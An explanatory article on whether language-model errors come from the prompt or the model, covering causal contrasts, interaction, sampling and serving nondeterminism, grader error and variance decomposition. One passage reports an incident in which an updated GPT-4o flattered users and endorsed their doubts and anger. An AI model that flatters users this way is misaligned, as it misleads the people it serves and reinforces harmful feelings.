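# Attributing language model errors to the prompt or to the model

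## What blaming the prompt or the model means

Attributing a language model's error means working out what accounts for a wrong or harmful answer, usually to decide whether to rewrite the prompt or replace the model. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. "Model" here means the program's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the behaviour they produce. "Prompt" means everything the model receives as input, including a developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's words, worked examples, documents fetched by a search step, and earlier turns of the conversation.

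People tend to blame an error on either the prompt or the model. In *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025) divide hallucinations (fluent answers that are false or made up) into those induced by a vague or misleading prompt and those that come from the model's training and architecture. Their rule for telling the two apart is natural, but it assumes that each error has only one cause. They suspect the prompt if the false answer goes away when someone asks more explicitly, and the model if it persists through every rewording.

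"Attribution" is also used in this literature to mean classifying errors by type, which is easy to confuse with the first use. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers*, trained a model to sort wrong answers into 6 primary and 15 secondary categories. Such a label usefully describes an error, but it involves no comparison with what would have happened under another prompt or model, which anyone deciding what to change needs.

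### One distribution, two inputs

Given a prompt x, a model with weights θ assigns a probability to every possible output y, written P(y | x, θ). It does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the steps:

P(y | x, θ) = P(y₁ | x, θ) × P(y₂ | x, y₁, θ) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂, θ) × …

Software normally draws each token at random from these probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different outputs. A run is one generation from a fixed model, prompt and sampling setting.

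*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a theoretical paper, splits the possible responses to each prompt into a valid set and an erroneous set. Adding up the probabilities of everything in the erroneous set gives the failure rate, the share of runs that go wrong:

f(x, θ) = the sum of P(y | x, θ) over all erroneous y

The prompt x and the weights θ both appear in every term of that sum, so changing either can change f. The weights are needed to define a distribution, and a prompt, even an empty one, is needed to condition it. Every output, good or bad, therefore depends on both, and the question "which of them caused it?" has no answer as it stands.

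Anh-Hoang and colleagues describe a hallucination as the model giving a false answer a higher probability than the true one. Both probabilities depend on the same prompt x and the same parameters θ, so the inequality doesn't show which of them caused the error. The description is also a little too strict, because with random sampling a false answer with a one in ten chance will turn up in about ten of every hundred runs, even if the true answer is far more probable.

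Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use the example of a light switch. Most people say that the switch makes the light come on, although the wiring, the bulb and the power supply are just as necessary. They single out the switch because somebody moved it last, and they don't think about the bulb until it burns out. In a deployed system, the prompt is often what somebody changed last, so people may blame it for an error that also depended on the model.

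### This one rather than which other?

A causal question must specify what is being compared before it can be answered. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) explains that "the causal effect of aspirin" means nothing until someone specifies the comparison, such as 150 mg by mouth daily for five days versus no aspirin. Similarly, to attribute a language model's error to the prompt or to the model, one must specify which other prompt or model it is being compared with.

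The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A company runs model A with prompt P, and 40% of runs fail. It also has prompt Q, which words the same request differently, and access to a second model, B. It tries all four pairings of model and prompt. The failure rates in this example are exact long-run rates, so differences between them are not due to chance.

| Failures per 100 runs | Prompt P | Prompt Q |
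|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 12 | 8 |

Start from the failing pair, A with P. Keeping the model and switching to prompt Q takes the failures from 40 to 10, which removes three quarters of them. Keeping the prompt and switching to model B takes them from 40 to 12, which removes 70%. An engineer who ran only the first comparison would say that the prompt did it. A colleague who ran only the second would say that the model did it. Both have a sound experiment behind them, and they disagree only because each has left the contrast unspoken. (How much of the spread in the table goes with each factor, and whether anyone can divide the 40 failures between them, are further problems with their own difficulties.)

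Epidemiologists have long known this pattern. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink, and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%, and drinking for 8 of every 12, or 67%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some cases needed both causes and are counted under each.

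They also retell the story of yellow shanks, a trait that fowl develop only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds several strains only yellow corn sees one strain develop yellow shanks and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who owns only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. A laboratory that runs the same prompt on ten models is in the first farmer's position, and a product team that tries ten prompts on its only licensed model is in the second's.

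The contrast also has to be specified exactly. *Causal Inference* warns about treatments that come in several versions. A patient might survive a heart transplant by one surgeon but die after the same operation by another, which leaves "the effect of a transplant" on that patient undefined. The problem is severe for "a clearer prompt", because there are thousands of clearer prompts and they need not share a failure rate. The finding in the table therefore applies only to Q.

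### Four ideas from causal inference

An intervention sets one factor to a chosen value and leaves the others alone, which reading old logs does not do. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, software that sends each query to one of several models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model may do worse in the logs only because its queries were harder. Intervening on the model would mean sending the same queries to both the larger and the smaller model.

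A potential outcome is the result that would occur under a given setting, whether or not anyone tried it. Suppose a customer gets a wrong answer from model A with prompt P. The causal effect of using P instead of another prompt, Q, is the difference between that result and the one Q would have produced on the same occasion, which nobody observed. The average effect is easier to estimate, because the company can use P for some runs and Q for others and compare the failure rates.

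Interaction means that the effect of one change depends on the setting of the other. In the table, moving from P to Q removes 30 failures per 100 with model A and only 4 with model B. UC Davis' *Chapter 5* gives the usual measure of interaction for a two-by-two experiment, which adds two cells and subtracts the other two. Here, that gives 40 − 10 − 12 + 8 = 26. If the result were zero, the better prompt would remove the same number of failures with either model, and the two engineers would have much less reason to disagree.

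A quantity is identifiable if the available data, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Frauen and colleagues imagine a team whose only evidence of quality is scores from a second language model, which rates long answers more highly. A prompt that produces longer answers will then score better even if users gain nothing. Scoring more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias. The team needs a different kind of data, such as human labels, or a defensible assumption about the judge's bias.

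### Why it fails, why it failed, and what to fix

"Why did it go wrong?" can mean at least three things: why the failure rate is high, why one particular output was wrong, or what would be easiest to fix. These questions can have different answers, and people switch between them without noticing.

A change can affect individual cases without changing the overall rate. *Causal Inference* gives an example with the 20 members of Zeus's extended family. Ten would die with a heart transplant and ten would die without one, so the operation has no effect on average. Yet it would kill six relatives who would otherwise live, and save six others. A prompt edit can likewise leave the failure rate at 40 in 100 while fixing the answers to some questions and breaking the answers to as many others. Someone looking only at the rate will report no effect, but the users whose answers broke still have a fair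 complaint.

Anh-Hoang and colleagues set out to determine where "a given hallucination" comes from, which is a question about a single output. Their two scores, however, measure how far failure rates stray from their average, one as the prompt changes and the other as the model changes. They then use the scores to recommend either prompt engineering or further training, though one pair of scores may not suit all three purposes.

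Editing the prompt may be the quickest fix for an error even when the cause lies in training. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and the new version began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the effect quickly, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. Its early assessment was that several training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check.

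Before that account appeared, Willison (2025) compared the old and new system prompts on his weblog and pointed to a line telling the model to match the user's vibe as a possible cause. He later added a correction saying that the line was not the cause, which OpenAI had confirmed, and that the prompt edit was a temporary workaround during the rollback. Other observers reported that the line had been there for much longer, so it was unlikely to explain the change by itself. The edit did help, but that only compares two prompts on the new weights. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT had become so different from the week before, which is what users were asking.

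### Causes that are neither prompt nor model

Random sampling is the simplest of these. Model A with prompt Q fails 10 times in 100. If a user gets one of those failures, then tries again with the same prompt and gets a good answer, only the random sample has changed.

Errors can also come from the serving software, which runs the weights and returns the text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a period of poor answers from its Claude models to three infrastructure bugs. One of them, in a compiler, could exclude the most probable next token from consideration. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. An engineer would have learned very little about the cause by rewording the prompt or retraining the model.

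Real incidents can mix these causes. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three separate changes. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works before it answers. It had added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of responses. It had also shipped a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. The bug is hard to classify because the fault was in the software but the result was missing input, so an investigator who compared only what the model received might well have blamed the prompt.

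The grader, the person or system that decides whether an output is a failure, can also produce failures by mislabeling good outputs. For this reason, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) distinguishes the model's prompt from the grader's. When the researchers tested three wordings of the instructions to GPT-5.2, with 50 scenarios for each, telling it to stay grounded and to hedge lowered the judged error rate by only 4 points, and roughly one in five chains of reasoning still contained an error. Changing the grader's instructions can change the labels without changing any answers. If the company in the example uses a language model as its grader, some of its 40 failures may be good answers that were marked wrong.

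### Who needs the answer

Prompt writers can change only x. If they wrongly blame the model, they wait or pay for a new one even though a prompt like Q would have removed 30 of their 40 failures. If they wrongly blame the prompt, they waste time and add instructions that can have side effects. Anthropic's length limit, for example, passed several weeks of internal testing. The company later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing system-prompt lines one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop with the limit in place for both models tested.

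Developers can change the weights, so if they wrongly blame the model, they may retrain it unnecessarily and risk introducing new faults of the kind OpenAI encountered. When they blame the prompt for a fault in the model, the weakness stays in the weights, and every customer who writes something like P will run into it again.

Evaluators compare models to help other people choose between them. An evaluator who used only prompt P would report that A fails more than three times as often as B. With Q, A fails 10 times per 100 and B fails 8. A buyer who plans to use Q but pays extra for B because of the first comparison gets two fewer failures per 100.

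Incident investigators have to explain what happened and prevent it from happening again, often while users or managers press them to name a single cause. They make a serious mistake if they stop at the first plausible one. Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on 7 April 2026 but did not fix the reasoning bug until 10 April. If its engineers had stopped investigating after the first fix, the tool would have kept losing its own reasoning in every session left idle for an hour.

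## Repeating the failure to rule out chance, serving faults and the grader

Investigating a failure starts with rerunning the same request many times, unchanged. This requires the whole prompt as the application sent it and the exact model version, because a provider can move a product name to new weights. The sampling settings must also match, including the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each token), any cutoff that excludes improbable tokens, and the reasoning effort.

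InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights were unaffected during the complaints of spring 2026, so the faults lay in what the tool sent to the model. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing one of these faults, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning after an idle hour. According to Anthropic, an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, and the engineers missed it even when they tested external builds. Anyone who retyped a user's complaint into a fresh session would probably have found nothing wrong.

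### How many runs

If k of n runs fail, the estimated failure rate is p = k/n. The estimate needs an interval around it, and the Wilson interval works reasonably well even for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

Twelve failures in 30 runs give an estimated failure rate of 40%, with an interval from 25% to 58%. With 120 failures in 300 runs, the interval narrows to between 35% and 46%. The count should exclude the run that prompted the investigation, since it would be included only because it failed.

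Investigators often rerun a failure a few times and stop investigating if it doesn't recur. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that n clean runs leave plausible is the f that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n when n is large. Thirty clean runs still allow a rate of nearly 10%, and three allow 63%. Model A with prompt Q, which fails 10 times in 100, would get through 30 runs without a failure about 4% of the time.

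Comparing two conditions takes more runs, and the number depends mostly on the size of the difference. For failure rates f₁ and f₂, the usual approximation for the runs needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

The two constants correspond to a two-sided test that reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none and detects a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time (its power). Distinguishing model A's rates of 40% with prompt P and 10% with prompt Q takes about 29 runs per prompt. For model B, whose rates are 12% and 8%, it takes about 880. A team that ran each prompt 30 times on model B would detect the difference less than one time in ten, and might well conclude that the wording had no effect.

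These intervals cover only the random variation in responses to one request, or one fixed set of requests, under one set of conditions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalyzes the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The leaderboard's published intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. He advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

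### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Setting the temperature to zero appears to remove chance entirely. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Running a prompt at a temperature of zero doesn't measure the failure rate users see. Suppose an answer depends on a single token, and the wrong choice has a probability of 40%. About 40 runs in 100 will fail at a temperature of one, but none will at zero. If the wrong token had a probability of 60%, every run at zero would fail. An investigator who wants to know how often users see the error should test at the temperature users get.

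Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. The differences inside a language model are much smaller, but they can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. Once one token differs, the model bases every later token on a different text.

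Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes in order to the timing of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines disputes this, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. It attributes the changes to batching, in which a server handles several users' requests together. The size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums, so the same request can get a different answer when the server is busier.

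The experiments suggest that batching is the main cause, at least on a shared server. Thinking Machines ran one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large Qwen model and got 80 different completions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, a serving program, which produced up to 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials normally and only one in every test in its deterministic mode. The fix slows the server. In a Thinking Machines test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

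Responses can differ in wording and still receive the same verdict, so the effect on accuracy has to be measured separately. Yuan and colleagues measured it with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. They used greedy decoding throughout and varied only the hardware setup: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, making 12 configurations. In the worst case, the standard deviation of a reasoning model's accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero with the 32-bit format FP32.

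The 9-point figure comes from AIME'24, a set of only 30 competition problems, on which a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. When the team sampled at random and averaged 64 runs per AIME problem, the standard deviation between configurations fell to 0.37 points. Rounding therefore matters little to someone estimating a failure rate from many runs at the ordinary temperature, but much more to someone who ran a prompt once at temperature zero and took the result as final.

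### Faults in the serving software

Unlike rounding, which is normal behavior, the three bugs in Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem were faults. One of them, a routing error, began on 5 August by sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

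With 0.8% of requests going to a wrong server, 30 independent reruns would have had about a 21% chance of reaching one at least once. But the reruns might not have been independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups. One engineer could have seen a run of bad answers while a colleague with the same prompt saw none, and more reruns by either of them might not have resolved the disagreement.

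The second bug sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that hardly belonged in the text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question. The third, the compiler bug, appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. The company's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and a test that checks only the final answer will then pass the response despite the corrupted text in the middle.

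A similar case followed in 2026, although the account is second-hand. According to SOURCE // NEWS, users of GLM-5 models reported garbled output, repetition and rare characters during complex coding tasks. The developers could not reproduce this in a standard setup, which suggested that the model was not the main cause. The anomalies appeared only when they simulated the live service and raised the load, and then in just 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. They traced the garbling to a mismatch in the intermediate results that a server stores to avoid reprocessing earlier text. At those rates, an investigator would need between 6,000 and 10,000 runs under the right load for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

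### When the grader is the unreliable part

So far every failure has counted as a real one. Suppose, though, that the grader catches a share s of the bad answers and wrongly fails a share e of the good ones. A model with a true failure rate f will then appear to fail at a rate of

s × f + e × (1 − f)

With s at 90% and e at 5%, model A's measured failure rate is 39% instead of 40% with prompt P, and 13.5% instead of 10% with prompt Q. A flawless model would appear to fail 5% of the time. The gap between the prompts shrinks from 30 points to 25.5, so detecting it takes about 43 runs per prompt instead of 29.

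An inconsistent grader can make a consistent model look unstable. If a model gives the same acceptable but borderline answer in all 30 runs and the grader fails it in 9 of them, the log has the same mixture of passes and failures that an unstable model would produce. The investigator has to read the saved answers to see that only the grade changed.

Messing measured how much graders matter on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. He took 36 of its prompts and four models' answers to them, then dropped three refusals. This left 141 items, each a prompt with one model's answer. Three language models graded every item under several wordings of the grading instructions. He then used a mixed model, a statistical method for separating sources of variation, to estimate what contributed to the variance of the mean safety score.

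| Source of variation | Share of the variance of the mean score |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Graders disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Graders responding differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Wording of the grading instructions, averaged over graders | under 0.5% |

Terms that involve the grader make up about 73% of the total. With only three graders, one eccentric could have produced this, so Messing repeated the analysis without each of them in turn, and the share stayed between 68% and 83%. The small figure for wording is easy to misread. It refers to the graders' instructions, so it is no evidence that rewording the tested model's prompt has little effect. Even for the graders, wording did matter, but in different directions for different graders, and the effects largely canceled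 out. (MLCommons, which publishes the benchmark, paid Messing's salary for the work.)

Noise between repeats of the same grading call contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the mean because it averages out over many items, but Messing notes that it is large for individual items. Having the grader mark the saved answer several times therefore helps when investigating a single failure, while using several graders helps more when reporting a failure rate. He projects that three graders with three wordings would cut the standard error of the AILuminate score by 49%, at nine times the cost of one grader with one wording.

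With a single grader, an interval can become less reliable as answers accumulate. Messing tested nominal 95% intervals based on one grader and one wording, using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all the graders and wordings only 78% of the time, because each had narrowed around one grader's judgments. Several graders can agree and still be wrong, so checking their accuracy requires human labels or items with known answers.

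### Signs in the data

Failures due to chance occur at the same average rate whatever the hour or the server. If model A with prompt P fails 40% of the time, batches of 20 runs will average 8 failures with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a batch with 16 failures is very unlikely to be bad luck. Rounding differences produce a more distinctive pattern. At temperature zero, the outputs start identically and then diverge at one token, often between two nearly equally likely choices.

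Serving faults tend to cluster. Failures begin on a particular date although the customer has changed nothing, or they are concentrated in one session, on one hosting platform or at the busiest hours. For example, the corrupted characters of August 2025 appeared on Anthropic's own service but not on third-party platforms. Comparing the dates with the provider's incident log can help, but a missing entry doesn't prove that the service was working properly. Anthropic believes that the compiler bug may have affected its model Opus 3 after a deployment on 25 August, but its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 only on 12 September. Early entries can also lack detail. Eight minutes after its first notice on 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected API components but no cause.

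A grading problem shows up when the verdict changes but the text does not. The failures it causes are concentrated among borderline answers, and the failure rate jumps on the day somebody replaces the grader or edits its instructions. In Messing's AILuminate data, 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and the variation was concentrated in the other 6%. If the failure rate stays near 40% across days, hosts and graders, the investigator can treat it as a property of model A with prompt P, and then vary each of them.

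## Splitting variance among prompts, models, questions and repeated runs

Once an investigator knows that a failure recurs, the next step is to vary both the prompt and the model in one experiment. In a crossed design, the investigator tries every prompt on every model, as the company in the example did, ideally with the same questions and several runs of each combination. The investigator can then see how much of the spread in outcomes is associated with each factor. Statisticians usually measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because in a balanced crossed design the variances of the parts add up to the total variance.

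### Four failure rates

The company's four failure rates average 17.5 per 100. Model A averages 25 and model B averages 10, so each is 7.5 away from the overall mean. Prompt P averages 26 and prompt Q averages 9, so each is 8.5 away. If the two effects added up, A with P would fail 17.5 + 7.5 + 8.5 = 33.5 times per 100. It actually fails 40 times, and the extra 6.5 is the interaction. The other three rates are also 6.5 above or below their predicted values.

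In symbols, the failure rate of model m with prompt p is

f(m, p) = μ + a(m) + b(p) + c(m, p)

where μ is the overall mean, a and b are the effects of the model and the prompt, and c is the interaction. Squaring each effect gives its contribution to the variance among the four cells.

| Source | Distance from mean | Squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 8.5 | 72.25 | 42% |
| Model | 7.5 | 56.25 | 33% |
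| Interaction | 6.5 | 42.25 | 25% |
| Total | | 170.75 | 100% |

The squares add up because the company ran each prompt with each model equally often. Squaring a + b + c also produces cross products such as 2ab, but these are positive in two cells and negative in the other two, so they cancel. If the company had run only A with P and B with Q, it would have seen a gap of 32 failures per 100 but could not have divided it between prompt and model.

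The 42% is a share of the spread among these four cells, not the share of failures caused by the prompt. If all four pairings failed 40 times in 100, there would be no spread to divide, but the failures would still need explaining.

### The law of total variance

The calculation so far has used failure rates, but an investigator usually starts with single answers, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let Y be the score of one answer and M the average score in its cell. Then

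Y − μ = (Y − M) + (M − μ)

Squaring both sides and averaging gives three terms. The cross term, 2(Y − M)(M − μ), averages zero, because M − μ is constant within a cell and Y − M averages zero there. What remains is the law of total variance:

variance of Y = average variance within cells + variance of the cell means

Scores of 0 and 1 with failure rate f have a variance of f(1 − f), which is 0.175 × 0.825 = 0.144 in the example. The variance of the cell means is 0.017 when the rates are written as proportions, so differences among the cells explain 12% of the variance in single answers. The prompt's share drops from 42% of the variance in cell means to 5% of the variance in single answers, although the data are the same.

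The other 88% lies within cells and mixes two things. Some questions are harder than others, and the same question can get different answers on different runs. Applying the law again separates them. For a single model, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, derive a split into three parts:

variance of Y = variance between items + variance between prompt variants of the same item + variance between runs

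An item is one question, and its variants are different wordings with the same correct answer. The first part of the variance is how much failure rates, averaged over wordings and runs, differ between items. The second is how much failure rates differ between wordings of the same item, and the third is the variation that remains when item and wording are both fixed.

### Wording or a coin flip?

*Brittlebench* tests how much small changes to a prompt affect a model's answers. Its published scores use only two parts of the variance, because Romanou and colleagues ran each wording of each question once. An invented example with four questions and four wordings shows how the score works.

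| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | right | right | right | right | 1 |
| Item 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| Item 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | ½ |
| Item 4 | wrong | right | wrong | right | ½ |

Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is ½ × ½ = 0.25. The items' shares of right answers are 1, 0, ½ and ½, which have a variance of 0.125. The variance within each item is 0 for items 1 and 2 and 0.25 for items 3 and 4, an average of 0.125. Half of the total variance is therefore between items and half within them, and *Brittlebench* would attribute the within-item half to the prompt.

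Now suppose that wording has no effect and the model guesses on items 3 and 4, with an even chance of being right each time. Four guesses produce two right and two wrong answers in 3 cases out of 8. The guesses could easily produce the same table, and the score would again attribute half of the variance to the prompt.

Repeated runs distinguish the two explanations. If the company ran every cell ten times and wording really decided items 3 and 4, each of their cells would contain ten right answers or none. If the model were guessing, about nine cells in ten would contain between three and seven right answers. When the results are less clear-cut, the investigator can estimate how much of the spread between variants is due to chance and subtract it. With R runs per cell and an observed failure rate p, the chance part is the average over cells of

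p(1 − p) / (R − 1)

With one run per cell, p is always 0 or 1 and R − 1 is zero. The formula becomes zero divided by zero, so we can't estimate chance variation from a single run.

Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and call their prompt share an upper bound. They assume that reruns would differ very little, and they ran the commercial model Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero. The earlier experiments on batching showed that this setting doesn't guarantee identical answers on a shared server.

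Temperature zero can also make a tiny effect of wording look large. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 51% with one wording and 49% with another. At temperature zero, the model is always right with the first wording and always wrong with the second, although at a temperature of one the failure rates differ by only two percentage points.

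### The mixed model

With several models, the investigator needs a separate term for each factor and pairing. Messing uses a linear mixed model, which writes each result as a sum. Leaving out his terms for temperature, it is

Y = μ + item + prompt + model + (item × prompt) + (item × model) + (prompt × model) + cell + run

The item term measures how hard a question is on average. The prompt term measures whether a wording does better or worse overall, while the item × prompt term covers wordings that help with some questions and hurt with others. The prompt × model term is the interaction in the company's table. The cell term covers effects specific to one combination of item, prompt and model, and the run term covers differences between reruns of that combination.

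A factor is fixed if the investigator chose its levels and cares about each one, and random if its levels represent a larger population whose variation the investigator mainly wants to measure. Messing treats items and prompt variants as random because he wants his conclusions to cover others he might have sampled. He treats models and temperatures as fixed because evaluators usually choose them deliberately.

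The company could treat P and Q as fixed if it only has to choose between them. If its customers write their own prompts, it needs to know how much prompts in general vary, and two are far too few to show that. Assuming that prompt effects follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for their standard deviation based on two prompts runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the observed value. With ten prompts, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value, even if each prompt's failure rate is known exactly.

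Confusing the two kinds of factor leads to what psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy. An experimenter tries a few stimuli, analyzes them as if they were the only ones possible, and generalizes to all stimuli. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who run a prompt once make a similar mistake. They take one output to represent everything the prompt might produce, and so mistake random variation between runs for an effect of the prompt or the model.

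Messing estimates the variances by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), as do Haase and colleagues. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the values that make the observed data most probable, but it treats the estimated averages as exact, which makes the variance estimates too small. REML corrects for this, much as dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the variance of a small sample.

A linear model can predict failure rates below zero or above 100%. A generalized linear mixed model avoids this by working with the logarithm of the odds, so that going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 30% to 46%. On this scale, the prompt's share of the variance in the company's table becomes 49%, the model's stays at 33%, and the interaction's drops to 18%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National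 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies generalized linear mixed models to benchmarks. It analyzes 22 AI models on three benchmarks, according to the summary *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*. The report distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain, because a different set of questions might have been harder or easier.

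### Single answers and average scores

The share of variance due to prompts or items can be very different for single answers than for an average score. Averaging over 200 items divides the item variance by 200, and averaging over four prompts divides the prompt variance by four. The table shows this for one model, with invented variances and eight runs of each of the 800 prompt-item combinations.

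| Source | Variance | Share for a single answer | Divided by | Share for the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.080 | 53% | 200 | 59% |
| Prompts | 0.001 | 0.7% | 4 | 37% |
| Item × prompt | 0.020 | 13% | 800 | 4% |
| Runs | 0.050 | 33% | 6,400 | 1% |

The prompt term, which measures how much better or worse some wordings are overall, explains very little of the variance in single answers. It is, however, the second-largest source of uncertainty in the average score, because that average includes only four prompts. Repeated runs account for a third of the variance in single answers but almost none of the variance in the average.

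In the same invented data, the *Brittlebench* score would overstate the effect of wording. With one run for each of many variants, it would combine the prompt, item × prompt and run terms and put the prompt's share of the variance at 47%. Wording accounts for 14% of the variance in single answers, and the other 33 percentage points come from chance.

Comparing two conditions on the same questions removes much of the variance that comes from the questions, since a hard question is usually hard for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured this for pairs of models on many benchmarks. With answers paired by question, differences between repeated runs typically contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies around 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach statistical significance without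 pairing. Pairing the answers and averaging over reruns reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. The same method works for two prompts on one model.

The split also depends on which outcome is measured. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analyzed logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets and tested small models of up to 4 billion parameters. In all but two of the models, the template explained much more of the variance in logits than the question did. But a template that raises every token's score equally changes neither the probabilities nor the answer, so templates can explain much of the variance in logits and still have little effect on failures.

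### What the experiments found

Haase and colleagues came closest to the full design for prompts, models and runs. They wrote ten prompts asking for things to do with a plastic bottle and ran each prompt 100 times on each of 12 models. An automated scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and each response's score was the average for its ideas. Haase and colleagues also counted the ideas in each response, a measure they call fluency.

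| Source of variation | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

(The fluency interaction is what remains after subtracting the other three.)

Prompts mattered about as much as models for originality and hardly at all for fluency, perhaps because none of the prompts asked for more ideas. The gains in originality came from prompts that asked for something different, by telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet or instructing it to think across several fields or avoid obvious ideas. Four of the ten prompts made only minor changes to the baseline, such as rephrasing it or adding spelling errors, and scored about the same as it did. If the researchers had tested only those four, the prompt's share of the variance would presumably have been much smaller.

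The interaction was large enough to change which model ranked first. Grok 4.1 came first with the "most creative person" prompt but fell as low as 11th with others, while Gemini 3 Pro always came first or second.

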